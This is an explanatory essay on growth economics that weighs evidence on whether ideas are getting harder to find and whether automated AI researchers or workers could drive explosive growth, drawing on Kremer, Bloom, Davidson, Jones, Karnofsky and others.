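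Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When he set it to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. The model also required population growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in the million-year series.

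### Toolkits and refugees

Anthropologists have looked for the same effect in much smaller societies by counting tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar result for 40 small societies that produced their own food. Population explained 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. Adding measures of how often food ran short did not explain any more of the variation.

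Hunter-gatherers seem to be different. In a study of early-contact North American groups, summarised in *Tool use as adaptation*, the environment predicted the richness of toolkits better than population size did. Groups at greater risk of running out of food had richer toolkits, perhaps because specialised tools made hunting and gathering more reliable.

Even where larger populations have more complex technology, invention may not be the reason. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) explains that a large group has more inventors, but it also has more people who know each technique, so it is less likely to lose one. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) notes that experiments have shown that larger groups are better at keeping a technology, but have not tested whether they are better at developing more complex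 ones. If larger populations mainly help by preventing loss, the historical link is less relevant to modern research, where forgetting is a much smaller problem than it was on a remote island.

One experiment produced evidence against the theory. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), successive generations of participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only those who saw a single predecessor's plane improved their flight distances over the generations, and people working alone improved about as much. Participants who saw more planes may have had too much to remember. An experiment with paper planes can't settle what happened to civilisations, but the same paper cites a review that disputes Tasmania's supposed decline. Tasmanians lost simple bone tools, but they made more complex things,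 including canoes and clothes.

Michael Peters's work on postwar Germany is probably the best evidence from a modern case in which population rose for reasons unrelated to local technology. About 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe settled in West Germany, raising its population by almost a fifth. Counties that took in more of them later had more manufacturing jobs and higher incomes per person. Peters's model implies that the refugees had raised average income across the country by about 12 per cent after 25 years. This is better evidence of causation than any ranking of continents, but it measures income rather than inventions, and a bigger local market can raise income without increasing innovation.

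### Why populous countries can be poor and uninventive

Belgium is richer than the former Zaire despite having fewer people because, like Luxembourg in Jones's example, it uses ideas from elsewhere. Kremer adds that this holds even if ideas take a very long time to cross borders, so testing the theory required regions that had no contact with each other.

Poverty can also hide the effect. People short of food and schooling may invent less, so a country whose population grows without better technology could produce fewer inventions in total. Kremer calculates that this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In the long-run model the problem doesn't arise, because population grows only after technology has improved, and income stays roughly where it was.

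Borrowing technology explains Belgium better than it explains China in 1800, which had a large population and plenty of existing technology. Garfinkel also cites North and South Korea. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, a difference that has far more to do with institutions than with population size.

### When output stopped producing people

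New ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to a larger population. In Kremer's full model, technology improves faster as population grows, but there is a limit to how quickly people can have children. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person starts to rise, and richer parents choose smaller families because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. Economists and demographers call this change the demographic transition.

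The world population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

Davidson uses the transition to explain why world output accelerated for thousands of years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both patterns. In these models, growth can accelerate while more output leads to more people, but nothing drives the acceleration once that link breaks. Roodman's curve cannot capture this change because its growth rate depends on output in the same way in 1950 as in 1500.

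If AI systems could do research, a richer world could again afford more researchers. History gives some reason to think that this feedback loop can more than offset the rising difficulty of research, but it's a poor guide to how strong the loop would be. Kremer combined the ancient pattern with modern growth rates to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, so λ/β is 2. At that ratio, doubling research effort eventually quadruples productivity. At Jones's ratio of one-third, it raises productivity by only 26 per cent. The estimates differ largely because Kremer's calculation attributes all of the modern rise in productivity to population growth, while Jones attributes only a small part to it.

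The historical evidence is even less useful for comparing automated research with the automation of ordinary jobs. The people in Kremer's data farmed, traded and raised children as well as inventing things, and few of them did research for a living. Garfinkel's list of probable causes of growth in farming societies includes clearing land, spreading better crops, acquiring draft animals, and small improvements that farmers discovered through practice. An AI that could do everything people do would therefore be more like an additional person in that record than an AI that could only do research.

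## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Forecasters use modern data to estimate how steeply research gets harder, because ancient population figures are too rough. They usually start with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which compares how fast technologies improved with how much research went into improving them. In almost every case, research effort grew many times over while the rate of improvement stayed flat or fell.

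### Measuring research effort and its results

The economists define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers raise corn yields by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model, it is constant. In a 2017 working-paper version of their paper, the economists concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

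The economists measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If such graduates earn $50,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 200 researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or microscopes. They used this measure because a simple count of researchers would leave out laboratory equipment and treat a mediocre scientist as equal to a brilliant one.

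Dividing by wages also matters because wages rise with productivity, so a laboratory with the same staff spends more every year even after inflation. Adjusting spending only for prices would make research productivity seem to fall even in an economy where Romer was right.

### What they found

For the American economy as a whole, progress is measured by productivity growth, and research effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the extra effort, since productivity growth dropped by less than half. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

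The working paper reports similar falls almost everywhere else:

| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | from a 3.4% fall to a 1.3% rise | −0.9 to 2.5 |
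| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7–7.2% | – |
| Listed companies | three decades | 4.5–14.5% | 0.9–1.8 |

The ranges reflect different ways of measuring research or results. Cotton is the only crop whose research productivity rose on one of the two measures of research spending but not the other.

For chips, the economists used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for more than four decades, but sustaining it took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The research figure covers about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, including several that are now obscure. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so a study that followed only companies that are famous today would exaggerate the increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, while the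 reasonable industry-wide measures range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

The medical results are more uneven. The number of new drugs US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while research effort has risen ninefold. According to a 2019 online appendix, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but a recovery in approvals reduced the overall decline to fivefold by 2014.

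For particular diseases, the economists compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But research productivity in cancer had risen substantially in the decade before 1985, so in some fields ideas seem to get easier to find before they get harder. And if all publications are counted instead of only trials, productivity in cancer research fell by only about a sixth between 1975 and 2006.

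The evidence from companies is broader but weaker. The economists judged research success at American listed companies by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. On average, it took about 15 times as many researchers to produce the same growth as 30 years earlier. Sales are a crude measure of ideas, and young companies tend to grow faster than mature ones regardless of their research. The baseline sample also leaves out decades in which a company shrank, although relaxing that rule changed the result very little.

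### Why chips have so many researchers and such a low β

Chip research productivity fell faster than the economy's, yet its β is far lower. The reason is that β measures how much harder research gets *for each gain in the technology*, not for each year that passes. With the parallelisation exponent λ set at 1, it equals the annual fall in research productivity divided by the technology's annual growth rate:

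- For chips, 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2.
- For the economy, 5 ÷ 1.5 is a little over 3.

Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014. At a β of 0.2, each doubling made the next about 15 per cent harder, so by 2014 a doubling was roughly 18 times as hard as in 1971. The economy's productivity has doubled far fewer times, but at a β of 3 each doubling makes further growth eight times as hard.

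Companies accepted the rising cost of chip research because the rewards were so large. Almost every industry can use a better chip, and Bloom and colleagues think this demand explains why chip research expanded faster than research in the rest of the economy. The expansion made chips improve rapidly, though each improvement made the next only somewhat harder to find.

One objection to this case, reported in an essay published by the OECD, is that packing in more transistors is only one way to improve a chip. Much research goes into energy efficiency, for instance, which the transistor count doesn't measure. If a growing share of research has other aims, the 18-fold figure overstates how much harder it has become to sustain Moore's law. The low β still seems fairly safe, because the appendix repeats the exercise with the chip industry's overall productivity in place of transistor counts and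 finds a β of 0.3.

The economy's β is less certain. Charles Jones later gave it as about 3, and it depends on the wage figures used. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to college, in which case average graduate pay understates what an equally able researcher now costs. The appendix allows for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers β to 2.5.

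The choice of λ makes little difference to the ratio λ/β. The working paper also uses a λ of 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. This reduces the annual fall in the economy's research productivity from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent, which lowers β too and keeps the ratio a little under 0.3.

### Why research might get harder

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Aspirin is already known, so anyone looking for a new painkiller has to search among compounds that earlier chemists missed or rejected.

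In 2009, Benjamin Jones proposed a different cause, which he called the "burden of knowledge". Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and that research teams were getting larger. Both trends would follow if people need longer to reach the edge of a field and can each master only a small part of it.

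If the easy discoveries have already been made, automated researchers will also find new ideas harder to find. The other explanation, the burden of knowledge, depends on having to educate every human researcher from scratch, which a developer avoids by copying a trained model. A β estimated from human researchers may therefore be too high for automated ones, but the size of the error can't be determined from these estimates because they combine both causes.

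The measured fall in research productivity may also have causes unrelated to the stock of ideas. Large companies may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. Governments may be funding too little basic science. Drug companies may be repeating each other's dead ends, as a 2016 paper by Akcigit and Liu suggests. Ekerdt and Wu argue that research productivity falls temporarily when research draws in people better suited to other work. If any of these is right, β doesn't explain all of the measured fall, and a forecast that assumes it does will be too pessimistic about what additional researchers could do.

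### Whether productivity is a measure of ideas

Alexey Guzey and co-authors dispute the economy-wide result, arguing that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation. Economists calculate it as the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital, so it reflects much besides new ideas. Charles Jones gives probably the clearest example, although he uses it to make a different point. Productivity in Italy and Spain fell for two decades. Neither country can have lost its know-how, so the more likely reason is that workers and money ended up in the wrong companies.

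The case studies are a good but partial reply to this. People can count transistors, bushels of wheat and years of life directly, and the research needed to improve them has also risen steeply, so the premise that research gets harder doesn't depend on productivity statistics. But the estimate of β for the whole economy, about 3, does depend on them, and forecasters need it to predict economic growth. Jones notes that the case studies also average about 3, but their estimates range from below zero to above 7, so a different selection of crops and industries could easily have produced a different average.

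### Evidence from patents and company records

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues observe growth, not ideas, in their economy-wide data. They assume that the two move together one for one and choose the β that makes the equation fit. Some value of β will always fit, and that value differs for every industry.

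Fort and colleagues split the question in two, asking whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They used confidential Census Bureau records of American companies from 1977 to 2021 and matched them to patents, which they treat as a count of ideas. Their data reproduce the familiar puzzle, with research spending up threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat. But several of their results don't fit the usual explanation:

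- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, *rose* between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, but even there the numbers of widely cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar went up.
- In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10 per cent got about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.8 per cent more.
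- After allowing for research spending, the average company's patenting showed a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.
- Companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years.

What weakened, especially after 2002, was the part of growth that companies' own patents don't explain.

How a company's patenting responds to its research spending is evidence about λ, the effect of adding researchers at a given time. Patents per dollar and patenting adjusted for research spending are more relevant to β. If each patent represents a fixed amount of new knowledge, a steady or rising number of patents for the same research effort implies a β of 1 or less, which is well below 3 but not necessarily zero.

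If each patent is instead a fixed *percentage* improvement, which is how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, the implied β is zero or lower. Growth should then have more than tripled along with the number of patents. It didn't, so either something else held growth back or the typical patent is now a smaller improvement.

The second possibility is that companies file for more trivial inventions than they used to, and patent offices approve them more readily. Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become less valuable, their link with company growth should have weakened, and it hasn't. That is a reasonable answer for patented inventions but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't cover ideas that nobody patents. The link is also only a correlation, and companies with good prospects may simply patent more.

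The two studies also cover different periods. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole economy fell about fivefold between the 1960s and the 1980s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. A data set that begins in 1977 misses much of the steepest fall.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that research has become more effective. Using Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the productivity gain a company gets from doing more research had increased sharply. They don't estimate β, but their result is hard to reconcile with the β of around 1 that Bloom and colleagues get from listed companies.

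Ando and colleagues attribute slow growth to competition. In their account, rivals' research has also become more effective, so each innovation goes out of date sooner. A company then has to keep replacing the know-how it loses, which reduces what its research adds to productivity growth. If they are right, giving every company a million AI researchers would speed up invention but also make innovations go out of date faster.

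The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation where Goldschlag works, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that a very large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs if falling research productivity is the main constraint, but that more researchers won't remove a constraint that lies elsewhere. The magazine Asterisk suggests one such constraint in an essay arguing that ideas may have become harder to sell, not harder to find. Fort and colleagues mention other possible constraints, including regulation, weaker competition and a decline in how much companies benefit from each other's ideas.

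### The premise helps the claim and also limits it

The growing difficulty of finding ideas is a large part of the reason to want automated researchers, since human populations can't keep doubling research effort every 13 years for much longer.

But a high β also makes it harder for growth to accelerate. Suppose that whenever productivity doubles, the richer economy doubles its number of AI researchers. With a β of 3, research becomes eight times as hard, so twice as many researchers produce only a quarter of the previous growth rate. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, research becomes only 15 per cent harder, and the growth rate rises by 74 per cent. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find more generally that growth becomes explosive only if the feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs the diminishing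 returns.

The critics imply a lower β, which would let AI researchers keep making discoveries at a good pace, but their evidence only partly supports the case for explosive growth. Fort and colleagues find that a company's own patents still go with faster growth, so additional ideas should still be worth having. They also suggest that companies may be gaining less from *other* companies' ideas, which would weaken the feedback loop because it depends on ideas spreading. If discoveries mostly stayed with the companies that made them, output would rise more slowly, and there would be less money to pay for the next round of researchers.

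## How automated researchers would restart the loop between ideas and people

Since the demographic transition, rich countries have turned extra output into higher incomes instead of more children. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if an economy could turn output into people again. He uses the example of a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an identical copy of anyone who walks in. The copy is an adult with all the original's skills, so copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run every experiment that she has no time for. Copies cost something to make, but nobody has to raise or educate them.

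### Karnofsky's toy economy

The example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. They can make one copy for every 10 units of output, so the first year's 100 units yield 10 copies. The 100 people also have five ideas, which together raise productivity by 5 per cent. If everyone, including the copies, keeps having ideas at the same rate, the economy develops like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth on the year before |
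|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 16.6% |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 32.9% |

By year 16, output more than doubles in a single year.

The acceleration depends on higher output leading to more copies. Output grows by a steady 5 per cent a year without the machine, when the population stays at 100, and by a steady 10 per cent with the machine but no new ideas. When the economy has both, each improvement lets the average person pay for more copies, so population growth rises from 10 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the tenth. Karnofsky also tried a version in which the population grew exponentially regardless of output. It ran for about 1,000 years without producing numbers too large for the spreadsheet, and he concluded that "the population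 dynamic is key".

The example generously assumes that ideas never get harder to find, by setting the difficulty exponent β at zero. With a β of 3, the estimate for the American economy, growth accelerates more slowly but still rises from 15.5 per cent in year 2 to 19 per cent in year 10. It keeps rising because the copies do ordinary work as well as research, and their work pays for more copies. A machine that produced only researchers would have a weaker effect.

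### Buying researchers instead of raising them

Existing machines can't serve as the Duplicator because they need people to use them. For example, Davidson (2021) argues in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that after ten billion laptops had been handed out, another billion would make little difference, but AI that could use a laptop as well as a person would remove that limit.

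Automated researchers would allow research effort to accumulate, and new ideas could increase the number of these researchers in three ways. Better software would let each chip run more of them, better designs would make each chip more powerful, and higher output would pay for more chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that hardware matching the human brain's computing speed would cost about $15,000. That figure depends on a very rough estimate of how much computing the brain does, and matching its speed wouldn't guarantee a researcher's abilities. Still, the price should fall as chips and software improve, whereas the burden of knowledge makes human researchers slower to train.

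### The threshold for acceleration

The simplest way to work out when this feedback outruns the rising difficulty of research is to assume that research effort R rises in proportion to the stock of ideas A, so that R = c × A, where c is a constant. This can happen in at least two situations:

- **A fixed stock of chips.** Here A measures the efficiency of AI software. If new software needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.
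- **A whole economy in which people still make all the goods.** Here A is productivity. If productivity doubles, output doubles, and a fixed share of output buys twice as many AI researchers.

Putting c × A in place of R in the research equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × (c × A)^λ / A^β = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since θ and c are constants, the exponent λ − β determines how growth changes as ideas accumulate. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, so the condition for acceleration is that the returns to research effort, λ/β, exceed 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the same condition in the other notation, as λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

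Suppose λ is 1 and A starts out growing by 2 per cent a year. The number of years that each doubling takes depends heavily on β:

| Doubling of A | β = 0.5 (λ/β = 2) | β = 1 (λ/β = 1) | β = 2 (λ/β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 35 | 50 |
| Second | 21 | 35 | 100 |
| Third | 15 | 35 | 200 |

With a β of 0.5, the growth rate rises by 41 per cent at each doubling, and A becomes infinite after 100 years. With a β of 2, the growth rate halves at each doubling, even though the number of researchers also doubles. The feedback loop still speeds growth in this case, letting A quadruple in 150 years instead of the 375 it would take with a fixed number of researchers, but it doesn't produce an explosion.

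Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, expresses the threshold as a rate of return of 1. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because each round then enables more research than the next round requires, and fades if it is below 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for the efficiency of AI software at 1.07, just above the threshold, but the 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 is consistent with both rapid acceleration and a quick fade.

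For the American economy as a whole, λ/β is only about one-third. In this model, automating research while people still made all the goods would bring a period of faster growth, which would then fade. Davidson discusses a similar result from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and gives three main replies:

- The temporary rise in growth could be very large.
- Research may get harder much more slowly in the fields that matter most for building AI. Besides the chip industry's β of 0.2, Davidson cites data that imply 0.15 for AI software, so the number of AI systems could grow explosively even if progress elsewhere didn't.
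- Automated researchers could work out how to automate the production of goods and services.

Tadepalli's later estimate for software weakens the second reply, since a β of 0.15 would imply a return of more than 6 if λ were 1. Davidson finds the third reply the most convincing. If that reply is right, automated research would be the first step towards explosive growth, but the acceleration would still depend on machines doing ordinary work, as in the Duplicator example.

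### What Good's argument leaves out

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

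The conclusion needs a further condition. Suppose one machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's argument establishes that the process can repeat, but whether it speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. In the simplest model, this depends on whether λ/β exceeds 1. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly treats Good's claim as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence.

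The simple model also doesn't quite describe what Good had in mind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that when A measures efficiency, the number of AI researchers explodes but each stays as clever as before. He suggests treating the model as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably choose the better mix of efficiency and intelligence improvements.

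### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson wrote the 2021 report to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. She thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of raising world growth to 20–30 per cent a year by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth to stay near 3 per cent, the forecast would have to be wrong.

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. At that pace, electrifying Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken four years.

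The report makes three arguments that growth this fast is possible:

1. **The long-run record.** The feedback loop that accelerated growth in the past could start again, with AI systems in place of people.
2. **Standard models of modern growth.** Many models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900 predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers.
3. **Ignorance.** Someone who distrusts all these models still knows that growth has risen enormously over history. If nobody understands why, nobody can confidently rule out another rise.

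The first two arguments overlap, since both depend on AI replacing human labour very widely. The ignorance argument is the hardest to refute, but it supports only a modest probability and gives no reason to watch research in particular.

Davidson calls explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain", with a probability of about 30 per cent. That estimate combines a 45 per cent chance that AI able to do any remote job arrives by 2080 with a 60 per cent chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. Only the 60 per cent figure is about economics, and it doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. Davidson warns that on a different day the overall estimate might have been as low as 15 per cent or as high as 60. The report also gives a 40 per cent chance that growth in income per person falls below 1.5 per cent a year, since without such AI the research workforce will probably grow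 more slowly.

### Benjamin Jones's review

No country has sustained growth much above 10 per cent a year, even while catching up with richer ones. Davidson replies that past growth rates would have misled someone in 1750, when world growth had never been far above 0.3 per cent a year. That person would have ruled out the 3 per cent of the twentieth century. Because growth has risen tenfold before, Davidson argues, it could do so again.

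Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, reviewed a draft of the report and wasn't persuaded. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he objects that comparing growth rates by their ratio is misleading when the early rates are close to zero. A rise to 3 per cent is a tenfold increase from 0.3, a hundredfold increase from 0.03 and an infinite increase from zero. It is more reliable to say that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, which is a weak precedent for a rise of 27.

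Davidson accepted that the ratio was a shaky basis for prediction, but noted that an economist in 1600 who measured changes in growth in percentage points would also have ruled out modern growth. The historical record is a good reason not to dismiss 30 per cent growth out of hand, but it isn't enough reason to expect it.

Jones also pointed out that if incomes doubled every two and a half years, they would be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years (or about 700 times higher at exactly 30 per cent a year). American incomes today are only about 100 times the level at which people starve. Growth on this scale would mean replacing airports, aircraft and pilots' skills with something vastly more productive within a couple of decades. People who own or depend on the old technology would try to stop that.

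Davidson suggested that incomes could rise a lot without so much rebuilding. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, achieved with goods and services that already exist. AI could also supply expert legal advice, teaching and therapy without any new infrastructure. The example of rich people's consumption seems too optimistic, because much of what they buy is housing, travel and other people's time. Jones replied that poor countries already fail to use much of the available technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson hadn't explained how AI would solve those problems.

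Jones and Davidson were closer on how long explosive growth might last. Jones calculated that a century of 30 per cent growth would make people 250 billion times richer, which he regarded as practically the same as infinite growth. He found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely. But Jones's main doubt applies to short periods too, because he expected the tasks that AI couldn't speed up to hold back the rest of the economy. For example, if AI scientists needed a bigger particle collider to choose between their theories, they would have to wait for somebody to build it.

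### Infinite output and physical limits

Some models that predict explosive growth also predict infinite output by a particular date. The economist Robert Solow mocked earlier models of this kind, remarking that it was one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Davidson replies that such models can still be informative before they break down. The same is true of ordinary exponential growth models, which describe the early spread of bacteria in a dish well even though the bacteria eventually run out of food.

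Ord shows that growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date, for instance if the growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every time A doubles. Ord adds that infinite growth requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing each generation always took six months, only 20 generations would fit into a decade, and 20 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. This is a good reason to distrust the dates that the equations give for infinite output, but much weaker evidence against a few years of very fast growth.

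Physical limits will eventually stop growth, since the economy can't use more atoms or energy than it can reach. Karnofsky and Davidson both accept this, but how close the limits are remains an open question. A decade of 30 per cent growth would multiply output about 14-fold, so a physical limit could prevent it only by taking effect before output reached that level. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits as an objection rarely calculate where those limits lie.

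Ordinary growth would run into some of the same limits. If the world economy kept growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, it would be 30 times larger after a century. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay, quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to support an economy of that size. Explosive growth would make the economy that large in 13 years, leaving much less time to find substitutes or build mines and power stations.

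Davidson also distinguishes a limit on productivity from a limit on output. Once a fully automated economy had the best possible technology, it could keep growing by building more machines until it ran short of materials or energy. Some bacteria can double their numbers every ten minutes in ideal conditions, which Davidson takes as a sign that complex systems can grow faster than 30 per cent a year. They can, but laboratory bacteria are given their food, while an economy would have to produce its own inputs.

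### What economists and AI researchers expect

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 give explosive growth almost no chance. In a 2018 survey that Davidson considers the best available, the average forecast for annual growth in world income per person was 2.1 per cent. No respondent gave more than a 10 per cent chance to average growth above 6 per cent. Davidson calls this the most compelling evidence for the conventional view.

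But the survey was a poor test of whether AI could change the pattern. It showed the economists growth data only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes. On average, the economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Standard statistical forecasts have a similar weakness, because they usually assume that growth varies around a constant long-run rate, which rules out a lasting acceleration whatever AI could do.

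AI researchers are more open than economists to the idea that automation could greatly speed up technological progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey that asked them how likely it was that progress would be more than ten times faster two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20 per cent. These researchers know more than economists about what AI might do, but probably less about how quickly an economy can change. The paper also describes the evidence on returns to software research as inconclusive.

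In its essay, FAI expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. One of its objections is that the models are too sensitive to their assumptions, since a slightly different exponent can change the prediction from fading growth to explosive growth, as it does at the threshold for λ/β. But Erdil and Besiroglu, who assume that AI can replace labour throughout the economy, find that growth would accelerate even if doubling all the machines raised output by only about 60 per cent. Their prediction of explosive growth therefore doesn't depend on a value just above a threshold. FAI's stronger objection is that returns to research measured today may not stay the same in an economy with vastly more AI workers.

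In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Two years later, Erdil co-wrote the Epoch AI essay that disputes the importance of automating research. The two positions are compatible because the forecast is for AI that takes over most or all of the work people do, and research is only a small part of that work.

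## What automating ordinary work does, compared with automating research

Automating all ordinary work can also restart accelerating growth. Some of the machines would make more machines, creating a feedback loop even if nobody came up with new ideas.

### Machines that make machines

A factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and output would be proportional to capital:

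Y = A × K

Output, Y, equals A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is productivity, the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output, the stock of machines grows at s × A a year, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose $100 of machines makes $50 of goods a year and the owners reinvest a fifth of that. They add $10 of machines, so both the stock and its output grow by 10 per cent a year before wear and tear. If the same machines made $150 of goods a year, growth would be 30 per cent.

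As long as A stays fixed, this growth is exponential, however fast it is. If A rises, the growth rate rises too. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Human researchers could make the improvements that raise A, so automating production can lead to accelerating growth even if research isn't automated.

Some ordinary jobs matter more to this loop than others. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which machines replace people only in making machines. Suppose the capital stock then grows by 30 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent rise in capital raises the output of consumer goods and services by a third of a per cent. Consumption then grows by 10 per cent a year, even though restaurants and hospitals still need people. An AI that could run mines, foundries and machine-tool factories would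 therefore do far more for growth than one that replaced every waiter and hairdresser.

Land and raw materials also limit the loop, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 per cent. If that share stayed at 5 per cent and the population was constant, output would eventually grow by 20 per cent a year for every 1 per cent a year that technology improved, compared with 1.5 per cent when capital's share is a third. But even a fully automated economy would eventually stop growing without new ideas to improve its technology.

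Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines stay expensive. A robot that costs too much to replace a worker on $40,000 a year might save money once that worker earns $200,000. But at 2 per cent wage growth, that would take about 80 years, so forecasts of automation within a decade or two still depend on better or cheaper machines.

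### Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu use this kind of model to work out how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30 per cent a year. They hold technology fixed, so nobody discovers anything. Output depends on workers and other capital, and savings can buy more of either. Using figures for the American economy in 2019, they get:

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

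Here c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does as much work as an average employee. If c is $15,000, as they estimate, and the saving rate is 20 per cent, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year. Each $100 of capital, including the AI workers, would produce about $150 of output a year, compared with about $29 in the United States in 2019.

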